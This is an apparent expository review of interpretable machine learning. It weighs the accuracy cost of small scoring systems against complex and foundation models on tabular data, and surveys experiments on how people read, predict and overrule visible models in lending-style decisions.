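Rudin's claim covers interpretable models of any size. A logistic regression with 40 features would support the claim if it were as accurate as a neural network. Cutting that model down to three features could still make it much less accurate, as Rudin and colleagues accept.

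### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why researchers find a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in some cases and not in others. They leave the definition of interpretability open and study what happens when a designer requires it. (Bell and colleagues, covered in the next section, instead measured explainability by testing users.) Let H be all the models a designer would consider and H_I the ones that count as interpretable. A learning algorithm picks the model with the fewest training errors, either from all of H or only from H_I.

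Let R(h) be the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, and let ĥ be the model that the algorithm picks from H. Then

R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)],

where the minimum is over all models in H. The minimum is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The bracket is the estimation error, which arises because a limited sample can lead the algorithm to a model that isn't really the best. The same formula holds for H_I.

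Every model in H_I is also in H, so restricting the choice to H_I can never lower the approximation error. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class gives the algorithm fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The classifier loses accuracy only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls.

Suppose the lender's best possible 20-feature model would misjudge 10% of new applicants and the best possible scoring system would misjudge 12%. The estimation errors below are also made up, but they shrink at a realistic rate.

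| Past loans | 20-feature model | Scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% + 6.0% = 16.0% | 12% + 2.6% = 14.6% |
| 800 | 10% + 3.0% = 13.0% | 12% + 1.3% = 13.3% |
| 20,000 | 10% + 0.6% = 10.6% | 12% + 0.3% = 12.3% |

The restriction improves accuracy with 200 loans, makes almost no difference with 800, and lowers accuracy by nearly two percentage points with 20,000. If the best scoring system were as accurate as the best 20-feature model, the lender would lose no accuracy at any sample size.

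The rate comes from a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the class is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of training cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. The estimation error is at most twice that gap. For a weighted sum of p given features with a threshold, d is p + 1, which makes 4 for three features and 21 for twenty. Ignoring δ, the lender needs about five times as many loans to get the same guarantee for the larger model. The advantage is smaller if the algorithm also chooses which three features to use, since that enlarges the class.

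These are upper bounds, and a complex model may do much better than its bound. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains a nearly perfect model, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. If the large class contains such a model and the small class doesn't, the large class may yield the more accurate classifier even with modest data. The analysis also assumes that the designer decides what counts as interpretable without looking at the training cases, which isn't true of a designer who trains ten models and keeps the most readable one.

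Restricting a classifier to a short, readable form can also make a good one harder to find. Consider rules of the form "refuse if A, or if B, or if C", where each letter stands for several conditions joined by "and". No known algorithm can efficiently find a good rule of this kind in general, so a designer may never find one even when a perfect one exists. Any such rule is equivalent to a much longer one made of "or" clauses joined by "and". An algorithm can learn the longer form efficiently, but with 20 yes-or-no features there are up to 64,000 possible clauses to choose from.

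### Why there may be a simple model among the best ones

Everything so far depends on how good the best small model is, which a designer usually can't know before searching for it. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and their co-authors argue that one can often expect a good one to exist. Their argument concerns the Rashomon set of near-best models, which Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, define as

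R(H, ε, S) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε},

where S is the training data, L(h) is the share of S that h misclassifies, h* is the model with the lowest such share, and ε is the chosen margin. If the lender's best model misjudges 10% of past applicants and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges at most 11%.

The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. The lender can choose three features from 20 in 1,140 ways and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5 in 1,000 ways. That makes 1.14 million scoring systems, even before setting a threshold. Suppose one in every 100,000 models in the larger class falls within the margin. If the scoring systems were like a random sample from that class, about 11 of them would fall within it too, and the chance that none would is about one in 90,000. If only one model in 100 million fell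 within the margin, the chance that any scoring system would is about 1%.

Simple models aren't really a random sample, but the argument doesn't require them to be if every complex model has a simple model that makes almost the same predictions. When the Rashomon set is broad, it will contain a simple model even if simple models are spread quite thinly.

Noise helps because it makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart. Suppose a model is wrong about the underlying reliability of a share e of borrowers, and that luck, such as an illness or an inheritance, reverses the outcome for a random share q. The model's measured error is then

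e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e.

When luck plays no part, models with e of 5% and 10% differ by five percentage points. If luck reverses 30% of outcomes, their errors are 32% and 34%, so a margin of two points now includes both. Reoffending and loan default depend heavily on events that no feature records, which may be why Rudin finds so little difference between algorithms there. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so luck does less to narrow the gap between models on image data.

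None of this guarantees a model small enough to use. Langlade and colleagues tested scoring systems on COMPAS data with 27 yes-or-no features. They let training error exceed the best model's by a set percentage of the gap between that model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. If those errors were 30% and 45%, a 1% margin would allow an error of 30.15%, and a 20% margin would allow 33%. Within the 1% margin, every scoring system had at least 14 non-zero coefficients. Within the 20% margin, some had only five. Some of the 14 coefficients may have been fitting noise, however, because the margin applied to training error and the training sets had only 500 cases. Rudin's three-rule list for the same county only had to match COMPAS, not come within a set margin of the best model.

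A simple model from the set may also treat individuals very differently from the best one. When two models give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong, so a model in the set can disagree with the best on at most 2L(h*) + ε of cases. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time, the two can disagree on about 20% of cases, so the lender could change the outcome for up to one applicant in five by switching to an equally accurate scoring system. If the best model is wrong 25% of the time, they can disagree on about half. Insisting on few features can also rule out fairer models. Among the scoring systems with at most five coefficients in Langlade and colleagues' 20% set, even the one with the smallest gap predicted reoffending for African-Americans at a rate 18.7 percentage points higher than for everyone else.

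### Cutting one equation down in steps

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, tested which parts of a model a designer can remove cheaply. They started from a fitted equation that multiplies the features together, each raised to its own power:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₘ^βₘ.

The predicted probability of default or fraud is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each exponent β acts as a weight on log x. They then made four simpler versions:

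- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest exponents.
- The directional rule also replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1. It records whether a feature raises or lowers the risk but not by how much.
- The scorecard turns each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition, such as "income is low", and gives it one to five points in proportion to its exponent.
- The tally gives every condition one point.

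In their example, credit utilisation has an exponent of 1.4, months employed −0.9 and age −0.4, so the scorecard gives 5 points for high utilisation, 3 for a short time in work and 1 for being young. An applicant who meets the first two conditions but not the third scores 8 on the scorecard and 2 on the tally.

Lumadjeng and colleagues used each version as a classifier on four public financial datasets. Defaults and frauds were rare in most of them, so a model that never flagged anyone would still have high accuracy. They therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are defaults or frauds, and recall is the share of defaults or frauds that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case usually raises recall and reduces precision. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random one has a PR-AUC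 roughly equal to the share of positive cases.

| PR-AUC | Random ranking | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan (loan default) | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraudecom (account fraud) | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Default (credit card default) | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
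| Creditcard (card fraud) | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning appears to lose almost no accuracy, partly because Lumadjeng and colleagues kept the smallest number of features that stayed within 0.01 of the full equation's PR-AUC on a separate validation set. The number of features they needed is more informative. On Loan, they went from 42 to seven (six in one of the paper's tables). On Default, they still needed ten to thirteen of the 26, which is more than most people could add up in their heads.

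They also prove a bound on how much pruning can change the score. If every feature lies between ℓ and u, and L is the larger of |log ℓ| and |log u|, then for every case

|log-score before − log-score after| ≤ L × (sum of the sizes of the removed exponents).

Every feature is scaled to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, so L is about 4.6. Removing exponents that add up to 0.1 can therefore change the log-score by at most 0.46. The bound is smallest when the designer removes the smallest exponents first, which justifies removing them in that order. The bound doesn't limit the loss in PR-AUC, because even small changes in score can reorder cases that were close together.

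The effect of dropping the exponents' sizes depends on the data. On Loan, the two strongest exponents are 1.92 and −1.77 in the version Lumadjeng and colleagues display, while the weakest is −0.12. The directional rule weights all seven features equally, and PR-AUC falls from 0.885 to 0.642. On Default, the rule's PR-AUC is 0.381, against 0.380 for the full equation, even though the two rank people quite differently. The researchers measured this rank fidelity with Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if two models put every pair of cases in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. It was 0.744 on Default, which means that, ignoring ties, the two models order about one pair in eight differently. A lender could replace the equation with the rule without lowering PR-AUC. If it kept the equation and offered the rule as an explanation, the rule would often misdescribe how the equation ranked people.

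A designer can often predict this fidelity before testing the rule. Lumadjeng and colleagues calculate the correlation ρ between the two log-scores from the exponents and the covariance of the logged features. They then convert ρ to a predicted τ using τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. For Default, ρ was 0.911 and the predicted τ was 0.731, close to the actual 0.744. The average error on Loan, Default and Creditcard was 0.017. On Fraudecom the error was 0.236, because its main features are small counts, which produce many ties.

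Turning numbers into yes-or-no conditions reduced accuracy the most. However, Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed nearly every cutpoint at the feature's median to isolate the effect of this step, and a median is a poor cutpoint for finding rare events. On Creditcard, three features remain after pruning and only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. If each condition holds for half of all transactions, independently of the others, one transaction in eight meets all three. Even if every fraud were in that group, only about 1.4% of the group would be fraudulent. The scorecard's PR-AUC of 0.018 is therefore about as high as these cutpoints allow. A card that gave points only for extreme values could do far better, and the methods in the previous section can choose among many candidate conditions. As Lumadjeng and colleagues acknowledge, the results measure the accuracy lost with one crude way of making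 a scorecard.

The strongest features in Loan are the interest received and the total paid so far, which a lender knows only after granting the loan. The model could therefore help to monitor existing borrowers, but not to choose between applicants. The exponents of these two features are nearly equal and opposite, so the score depends largely on the ratio of interest to total payments, which two separate median cuts can't capture.

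Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the four simplified versions for Loan and Fraudecom to 36 people and analysed the answers of 34, of whom 14 had a background in finance or risk and 20 were AI researchers. Respondents found the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally easier to understand than the pruned equation. The two groups disagreed about which they would use in practice. Finance respondents chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and a scorecard or tally in 29%, while AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

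The sample is small (57% is 16 of 28 choices), and respondents didn't see how well each version predicted. The survey also recorded what people said they would use and did not observe them making decisions. Between 92% and 100% of answers about how a given condition affected the prediction were correct, but answering those questions doesn't require working out the decision itself. A reader can't work out the decision from a directional rule in words, because "Predict default when total interest received is high" and six similar phrases don't specify how high, or what happens when only some of them hold.

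### The gap on current benchmarks

Rudin made the argument in 2018, when boosted trees were among the strongest methods for tabular data. Many of the best results now come from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of other tables, often synthetic ones. They take a new dataset's labelled cases as input and predict labels for the other cases without further training.

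TabArena, a public benchmark, compares these models with older methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its rankings from the end of October 2026. The rankings include that paper's own model, but the figures below are for other methods. TabArena rates methods using Elo, a system from chess. A 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of beating the other method on a dataset, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The table also gives TabArena's "improvability", the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the best method for each dataset were used instead.

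| Method, 38 classification datasets | Elo | Chance of beating the additive model | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 98% | 4% |
| CatBoost, tuned (boosted trees) | 1,391 | 67% | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned (additive model) | 1,268 | – | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | 1,027 | 20% | 33% |

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and sums the results. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, learns these curves with boosted trees and can add some interactions between pairs of features. If the best method had an error of 10 on some dataset, the improvability figures would correspond to errors of about 10.4 for LimiX-2, 12.4 for CatBoost, 12.9 for the EBM and 15.0 for the linear model. Rudin's claim still holds fairly well when additive models are compared with boosted trees, but not when they are compared with the newest foundation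 models. A plain linear model is well behind all of these.

This gap is recent. On the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025), the top method led tuned CatBoost by 94 Elo points across all the datasets, including those where the task is to predict a number. By October 2026 the lead was 568. The comparison is rough, because Elo depends on which other methods are in the ranking. The restricted-class analysis suggests one reason for the change. A foundation model has learned from other tables before it is given the lender's 200 loans, so it may lose less to estimation error than a complex model trained from scratch. This could shrink a scoring system's advantage on small datasets.

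Elo shows how often one method beats another, but a method can win nearly every time by a tiny amount. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compared methods on six common datasets, repeating each comparison on 1,000 random splits of the data. The AUROC of XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, was 0.001 to 0.023 higher than that of an EBM without interactions and 0.007 to 0.057 higher than that of logistic regression. The largest gaps were on German credit data, where XGBoost scored 0.815, the EBM 0.792 and logistic regression 0.758. The EBM beat a random forest on four of the six datasets.

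Foundation models don't win on every dataset either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports results on eight clinical datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost by 0.014 on diabetes and 0.016 on heart disease, but lost by 0.027 and 0.033 on two large collections of intensive-care records.

On some problems, the choice of model hardly affects accuracy. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. With 37 features, the best model, a foundation model, had an AUROC of 0.8440, compared with 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The EBM met the researchers' preset standard of scoring at most 0.005 below any alternative.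 It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the best foundation model took over 19 minutes.

None of these comparisons measures what a three-feature scoring system would lose. TabArena includes no scoring systems or single small trees, and an EBM with 37 curves is readable but not small. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did measure the effect of removing features. Their full set of 39 included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack and so reveal the outcome. Dropping those two lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. Keeping only the 15 features that people could report without a clinician's involvement lowered it by about another 0.02. With those 15, logistic regression scored 0.8192 and the best model 0.8225. Removing features therefore lowered AUROC several times as much as using logistic regression instead of the best model did. However,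 Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose the 15 by who could supply the answers, so an algorithm free to pick the 15 most useful features might have lost less.

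## Do people use a model better when it shows them less?

A lender that gives up some accuracy for a smaller model usually expects its staff to use the smaller model better. A loan officer might become better at predicting the model's output, following it when it is right, or overruling it when it is wrong. Experiments that measure these abilities separately do not support the assumption, which designers often make, that a short, readable model improves all three together.

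### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

The largest of these tests comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and pre-registered each one, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. The model predicted a price rather than a category, but it was a weighted sum like a scoring system. One version used two features:

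price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Each participant saw one of the two versions, either with its coefficients or with only its predictions, which made four groups. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000, with one exception described below. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

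In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had odd layouts, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. One of these, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 came from the bathrooms.

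The table gives the main results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The paper reports d only for participants' stated confidence, so these values are approximate conversions from its test statistics and group sizes.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 (1,250 people) | Experiment 2 (750) | Experiment 3 (1,000) | Experiment 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
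| Error in predicting the model: visible two-feature model against the other three groups | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower | – | – |
| Distance from the model's prediction, ordinary apartments: visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature model | 0.06 greater (not significant) | 0.06 greater (not significant) | 0.09 smaller (not significant) | – |
| Distance from the model's inflated prediction, three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden coefficients | 0.19 smaller | 0.34 smaller | 0.01 smaller (not significant) | 0.37 smaller (without a warning) |

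People were much better at predicting the visible two-feature model. The effect size (d = 0.88) means that a random person shown that model would predict better than a random person from the other groups about 73% of the time.

However, they did not follow the model significantly more closely, even though doing so would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's predictions made larger errors on average than the model did. Any benefit that the first experiment missed was probably small, since the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.11 closer to the model to 0.23 further away. People in this experiment reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one (d = 0.23), but their estimates didn't reflect it. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was only 0.07 and not significant.

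The third experiment used another measure of following, the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Nor did it matter significantly whether the researchers attributed the predictions to a model or to a human expert.

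Having a model at all mattered much more than how it looked. In the first experiment, people with any of the four versions estimated ordinary prices far better than people without a model (d ≈ 1.1).

### Why visible coefficients hid mistakes

In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who didn't. The coefficients might have been expected to help them catch the error, since anyone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 can work out that a small apartment with three bathrooms will come out too expensive. The second experiment divided all prices by ten to bring them near the American median, so unfamiliar New York prices don't explain the result.

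The evidence from the other odd apartment is less consistent. It was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000, and the eight-feature model gave a lower figure. Seeing the coefficients had no significant effect on how far people moved from the model's prediction, but it left their estimates further from the true price. People with no model came closer to that price than people with one.

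The harm disappeared in the third experiment. Participants had estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, which may have made them look carefully at each apartment. The researchers also noted that in the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could predict the model well had therefore just written down a price that was too high, and may have stuck close to it.

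The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction first. The harm returned, so it doesn't depend on that guess. Some participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and telling them to take this into account. With the message, the effect of visible coefficients on the three-bathroom apartment fell from 0.37 to zero. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, it fell from 0.35 to 0.16, which was no longer significant. Chance could easily produce the second drop but not the first. The warning may therefore have removed the harm for the first apartment and only reduced it for the second.

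Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the odd layout. They support this with a post hoc analysis, one they decided on after seeing the results. In the first two experiments, the group with the visible eight-feature model had the most to read and did worst on ordinary apartments:

- They were worse at predicting the model than the other three groups (d of 0.58 and 0.68).
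- They strayed further from its predictions (0.17 and 0.23).
- Their own price estimates were less accurate (0.20 and 0.45).

These experiments are reasonable evidence that a long visible model is hard to use, but weaker evidence that overload explains the missed mistakes. If overload were the cause, people should have been worse at catching mistakes with eight coefficients than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect like that. In the fourth experiment, the harm appeared even though the formula had only three numbers. Perhaps a visible sum makes a prediction look justified, so people stop questioning it. The warning doesn't show whether this is the reason, because it both pointed out the layout and told people to consider it.

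A pilot for the third experiment suggests another drawback of a memorable model. After a few apartments, people who could see the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its prediction than other people did, even before seeing that prediction. They had apparently started to price apartments by the model's rule. This helps if the rule is good, but a loan officer who has absorbed the lender's points this way can no longer check them independently.

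### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of lines in a rule-based explanation, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition appeared. The study used invented aliens, with their own tastes in food and their own medical treatments, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants saw an alien's situation, a set of rules and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation fitted the rules. Extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did.

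Lage and colleagues extended these experiments by also asking people to predict a recommendation or say whether a change in the alien's situation would alter the answer. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't pause for too long. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
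|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction | 13.7 | 21.0 |

The last row comes from the experiment on length. After a correction for the number of tests, new concepts and "what if" questions had significant effects in both settings, and repetition had none in either. The two measures of length were significant only for medicines, according to the paper's table. (Its text says recipes, apparently by mistake.)

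A new concept added about five times the burden of a new line. But people could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien, while the researchers made every new concept necessary for the answer. The number of steps a reader has to follow may therefore matter more than the amount of text. If so, a long rule list that settles most applications in two steps could be easier to use than a short one in which every line matters. Decision sparsity would then matter more than global sparsity in classifiers, though the experiments didn't test this directly.

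None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of making a correct prediction when the task involved medicines, and under a fifth when it involved recipes. This is a problem for applicants, who usually want to know what would change the result.

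The accuracy finding applies to people who had shown they could do the task, since the researchers excluded 59% of those they recruited. Participants also had no deadline, and when the researchers asked for quick answers in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might not take the extra seconds, and could make mistakes as a result.

### When readable models were no easier

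These experiments compare ways of presenting a model that people can at least partly read. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked whether people understand readable models better than black boxes in the first place. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. For the school workers, the models predicted whether a Portuguese pupil would fail the final year of high school; for the real estate workers, whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

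Each person used one readable model, a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the black box with SHAP, a post-hoc method that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Everyone also saw each feature's overall importance in the model. They then predicted the model's output for one pupil or house and named the feature that was most important in the model.

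Neither task showed a significant difference between readable models and black boxes. The p-values were 0.30 in both settings for predicting the output, and 0.09 and 0.11 for naming the feature. People also rated the readable models as significantly more confusing. (The paper's discussion says that none of its four measures differed, but its own statistics contradict this for confusion in both settings and for perceived understanding in housing.)

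People were worst at naming the most important feature when they were shown the decision tree. In the school survey, 65 of 83 people correctly chose the first-year grade with the tree, compared with 72 of 77 with the linear regression. In the housing survey, answers for the tree were split between living area (30 of 76), size above ground (24) and the house's grade (20), so at most 39% can have been right. Bell and colleagues suggest that people picked whichever feature was at the top of the diagram, or one near the bottom. A feature's position in the tree is a poor guide to its importance, because a feature that appears several times lower down can matter more overall than the one at the top.

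These results don't show that people understood the random forest. Those who used it without SHAP saw only a description and the importance of each feature, so the answer to the second task was on the screen. Knowing that the first-year grade matters most may also be enough to guess whether a pupil will fail. Each person did each task only once per model, and the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that the models were equally easy. Some people also misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the pupil or house they were shown.

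Like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, Bell and colleagues attribute their results to information overload. About a third of Bell and colleagues' participants reported being confused. In the school survey, these participants were much worse at predicting the output than the others, except when they had the black box without SHAP. But the subgroups were small, and people rated their confusion after doing the tasks, so some may have felt confused because they found the tasks hard for other reasons.

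Bell and colleagues also argue that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. Their housing results support this less well than they seem to. Among the quarter of houses with the highest scores, the best black box, XGBoost, had a precision of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best readable model. But the people in the survey used a random forest, which had a precision of 0.78, the same as the decision tree.

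Despite these weaknesses, the study is a good reason not to assume that a small model is always easier to understand. A tree makes it easy to trace one case but hard to judge which feature matters most overall. Linear coefficients make it easier to compare features, but people who had them did relatively badly at predicting single cases. A designer therefore has to know which question people will ask before choosing the form of the model.

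### Reasoning with rules and with weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people use explanations to reach an answer. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they are edible, using six features each. They explained each network with a simpler model, either a decision tree ("rules") or a weighted sum ("weights"), that agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the study.

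First, 24 students thought aloud while they worked. When given weights, some did the multiplication and addition roughly, ignoring small terms. Others skipped the arithmetic and noted only which features counted for or against a class and whether their values looked high or low. When given rules, students followed the path from the top of the tree, comparing one value with one threshold at a time.

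In the main study, 340 people made 40 predictions of the network's output, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Among people given rules, accuracy on wine fell from 74.8% with the tree in view to 63.9% from memory, and on mushrooms it fell from 78.7% to 63.9%. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. The students' strategies suggest why. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall a feature and a threshold at every step, and one mistake can send them down the wrong branch. Someone using weights can manage with a rough sense of which way each feature pushes the prediction.

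Neither weights nor rules were better overall. On the wine task, people working from memory scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules. On the mushroom task, people who could see the explanation scored 78.7% with rules and 65.6% with weights. The researchers attribute the mushroom result partly to the features' less linear effects, which suited a tree better.

People then had the harder task of changing one feature so that the network's output would flip. On wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules only 26.8%. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold in the tree. Since the tree only approximated the network, crossing its threshold didn't guarantee a different output. Some students in the first study had also repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used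 a computer simulation of their participants' reasoning to estimate that people with rules did this in about 43% of trials. That figure depends on the simulation being right, as nobody observed the strategies directly in the main study.

Making the explanation smaller had no significant effect. People did about as well with three weights as with six, and with a tree two questions deep as with one three questions deep. These are all small models, so a lender can learn little from the result about replacing 20 features with three. It does suggest little benefit to the reader from cutting six features to three, especially if the cut reduces accuracy. The researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, so less able readers might have benefited more from smaller explanations.

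### Predicting a model without knowing what it uses

Most of these studies treat correct predictions as a sign of understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found that the two don't always go together. They varied the soundness of an explanation but kept its length the same. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A line belonged to one class if it had a peak in a particular region and to the other if it had a valley there. The region moved from line to line, and there were many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation to find it. The explanation was a coloured band that was meant to show which part of the line the AI had used. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the band covered the right region.

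After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants classified 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% on average.

| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% sound than when they were 100% sound. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show whether slightly unsound explanations reduce accuracy.

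Even with a perfect explanation, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the lines right. When the researchers asked these 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else (such as the overall trend), and two named no pattern. This analysis was exploratory and the numbers are small. Some people may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words, while others may have learned to match shapes to classes without working out the rule.

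The difference between predicting a model's decisions and understanding the reasons for them would matter to an auditor. Suppose a loan officer believes that the lender's model penalises people who make many applications for credit, when it penalises missed payments. If the same people tend to do both, the officer will predict most refusals correctly. But the officer will be wrong about an applicant who has made many applications and never missed a payment, and may give refused applicants a false reason.

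Asking people whether they understand wouldn't reliably reveal the problem. In the group with 55% overlap, which did barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings of the explanations were related to accuracy only in the group with perfect explanations, mainly among people who were already predicting well.

### From a short session to a real decision

All of these studies were short. Bell and colleagues' surveys took people about nine or ten minutes, and the median participant in Baer and colleagues' experiment took twelve. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study took 51 minutes on average. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed each person at most 22 apartments in their first experiment. But a loan officer may use the same model for years. With practice, the officer might find the coefficients less distracting and pay more attention to unusual applicants.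 The officer might also get used to agreeing with the model and stop checking it.

Most participants were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so participants earned no more for careful estimates. The teachers in Bell and colleagues' study were closest to the intended users but, as the researchers point out, had no connection with a real pupil. Where researchers excluded people who failed practice or comprehension questions, the results probably overstate how well the public would do, since a lender can train its officers but can't screen out applicants who find its letters confusing.

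Most of the studies also differ from lending because they asked people about the model itself, which is closer to what an auditor does. Only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to make the judgment that the model was supposed to help with. Even in their apartment experiments, the mistakes people had to catch were unusually easy to spot, because most adults know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms. A missed payment recorded by clerical error looks the same on screen as a genuine one. To catch it, a loan officer needs information from outside the model, whether or not the coefficients are shown.

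The size of these effects may therefore be different in a bank, and the harm from visible coefficients might not appear there. It disappeared in one of the four apartment experiments after a fairly small change in procedure. The gap between the abilities is better established. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and in two separate experiments people did not follow the model they could predict best significantly more closely than the others. A lender that has tested only whether its officers can predict the model still doesn't know whether they will catch its errors. To find out, it could give them a mix of ordinary applications and past ones it knows the model got wrong, and count how many of the errors they overrule.

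## What can a fuller explanation reveal that a short one hides?

A fuller explanation can reveal faults in parts of a model that a short one leaves out. If a lender shows its officers one reason for each refusal, they can dispute that reason, but they can't notice that the model also raises scores for something it shouldn't. This is the main argument for showing more, whether by building a richer model or by describing the same model more fully.

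### Curves in place of points

The lender's scoring system gives 2 points to anyone who uses over half of their available credit, whether they use 51% of it or 99%. An additive model replaces the points with a curve, so the effect can grow gradually:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The log-odds of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)), β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

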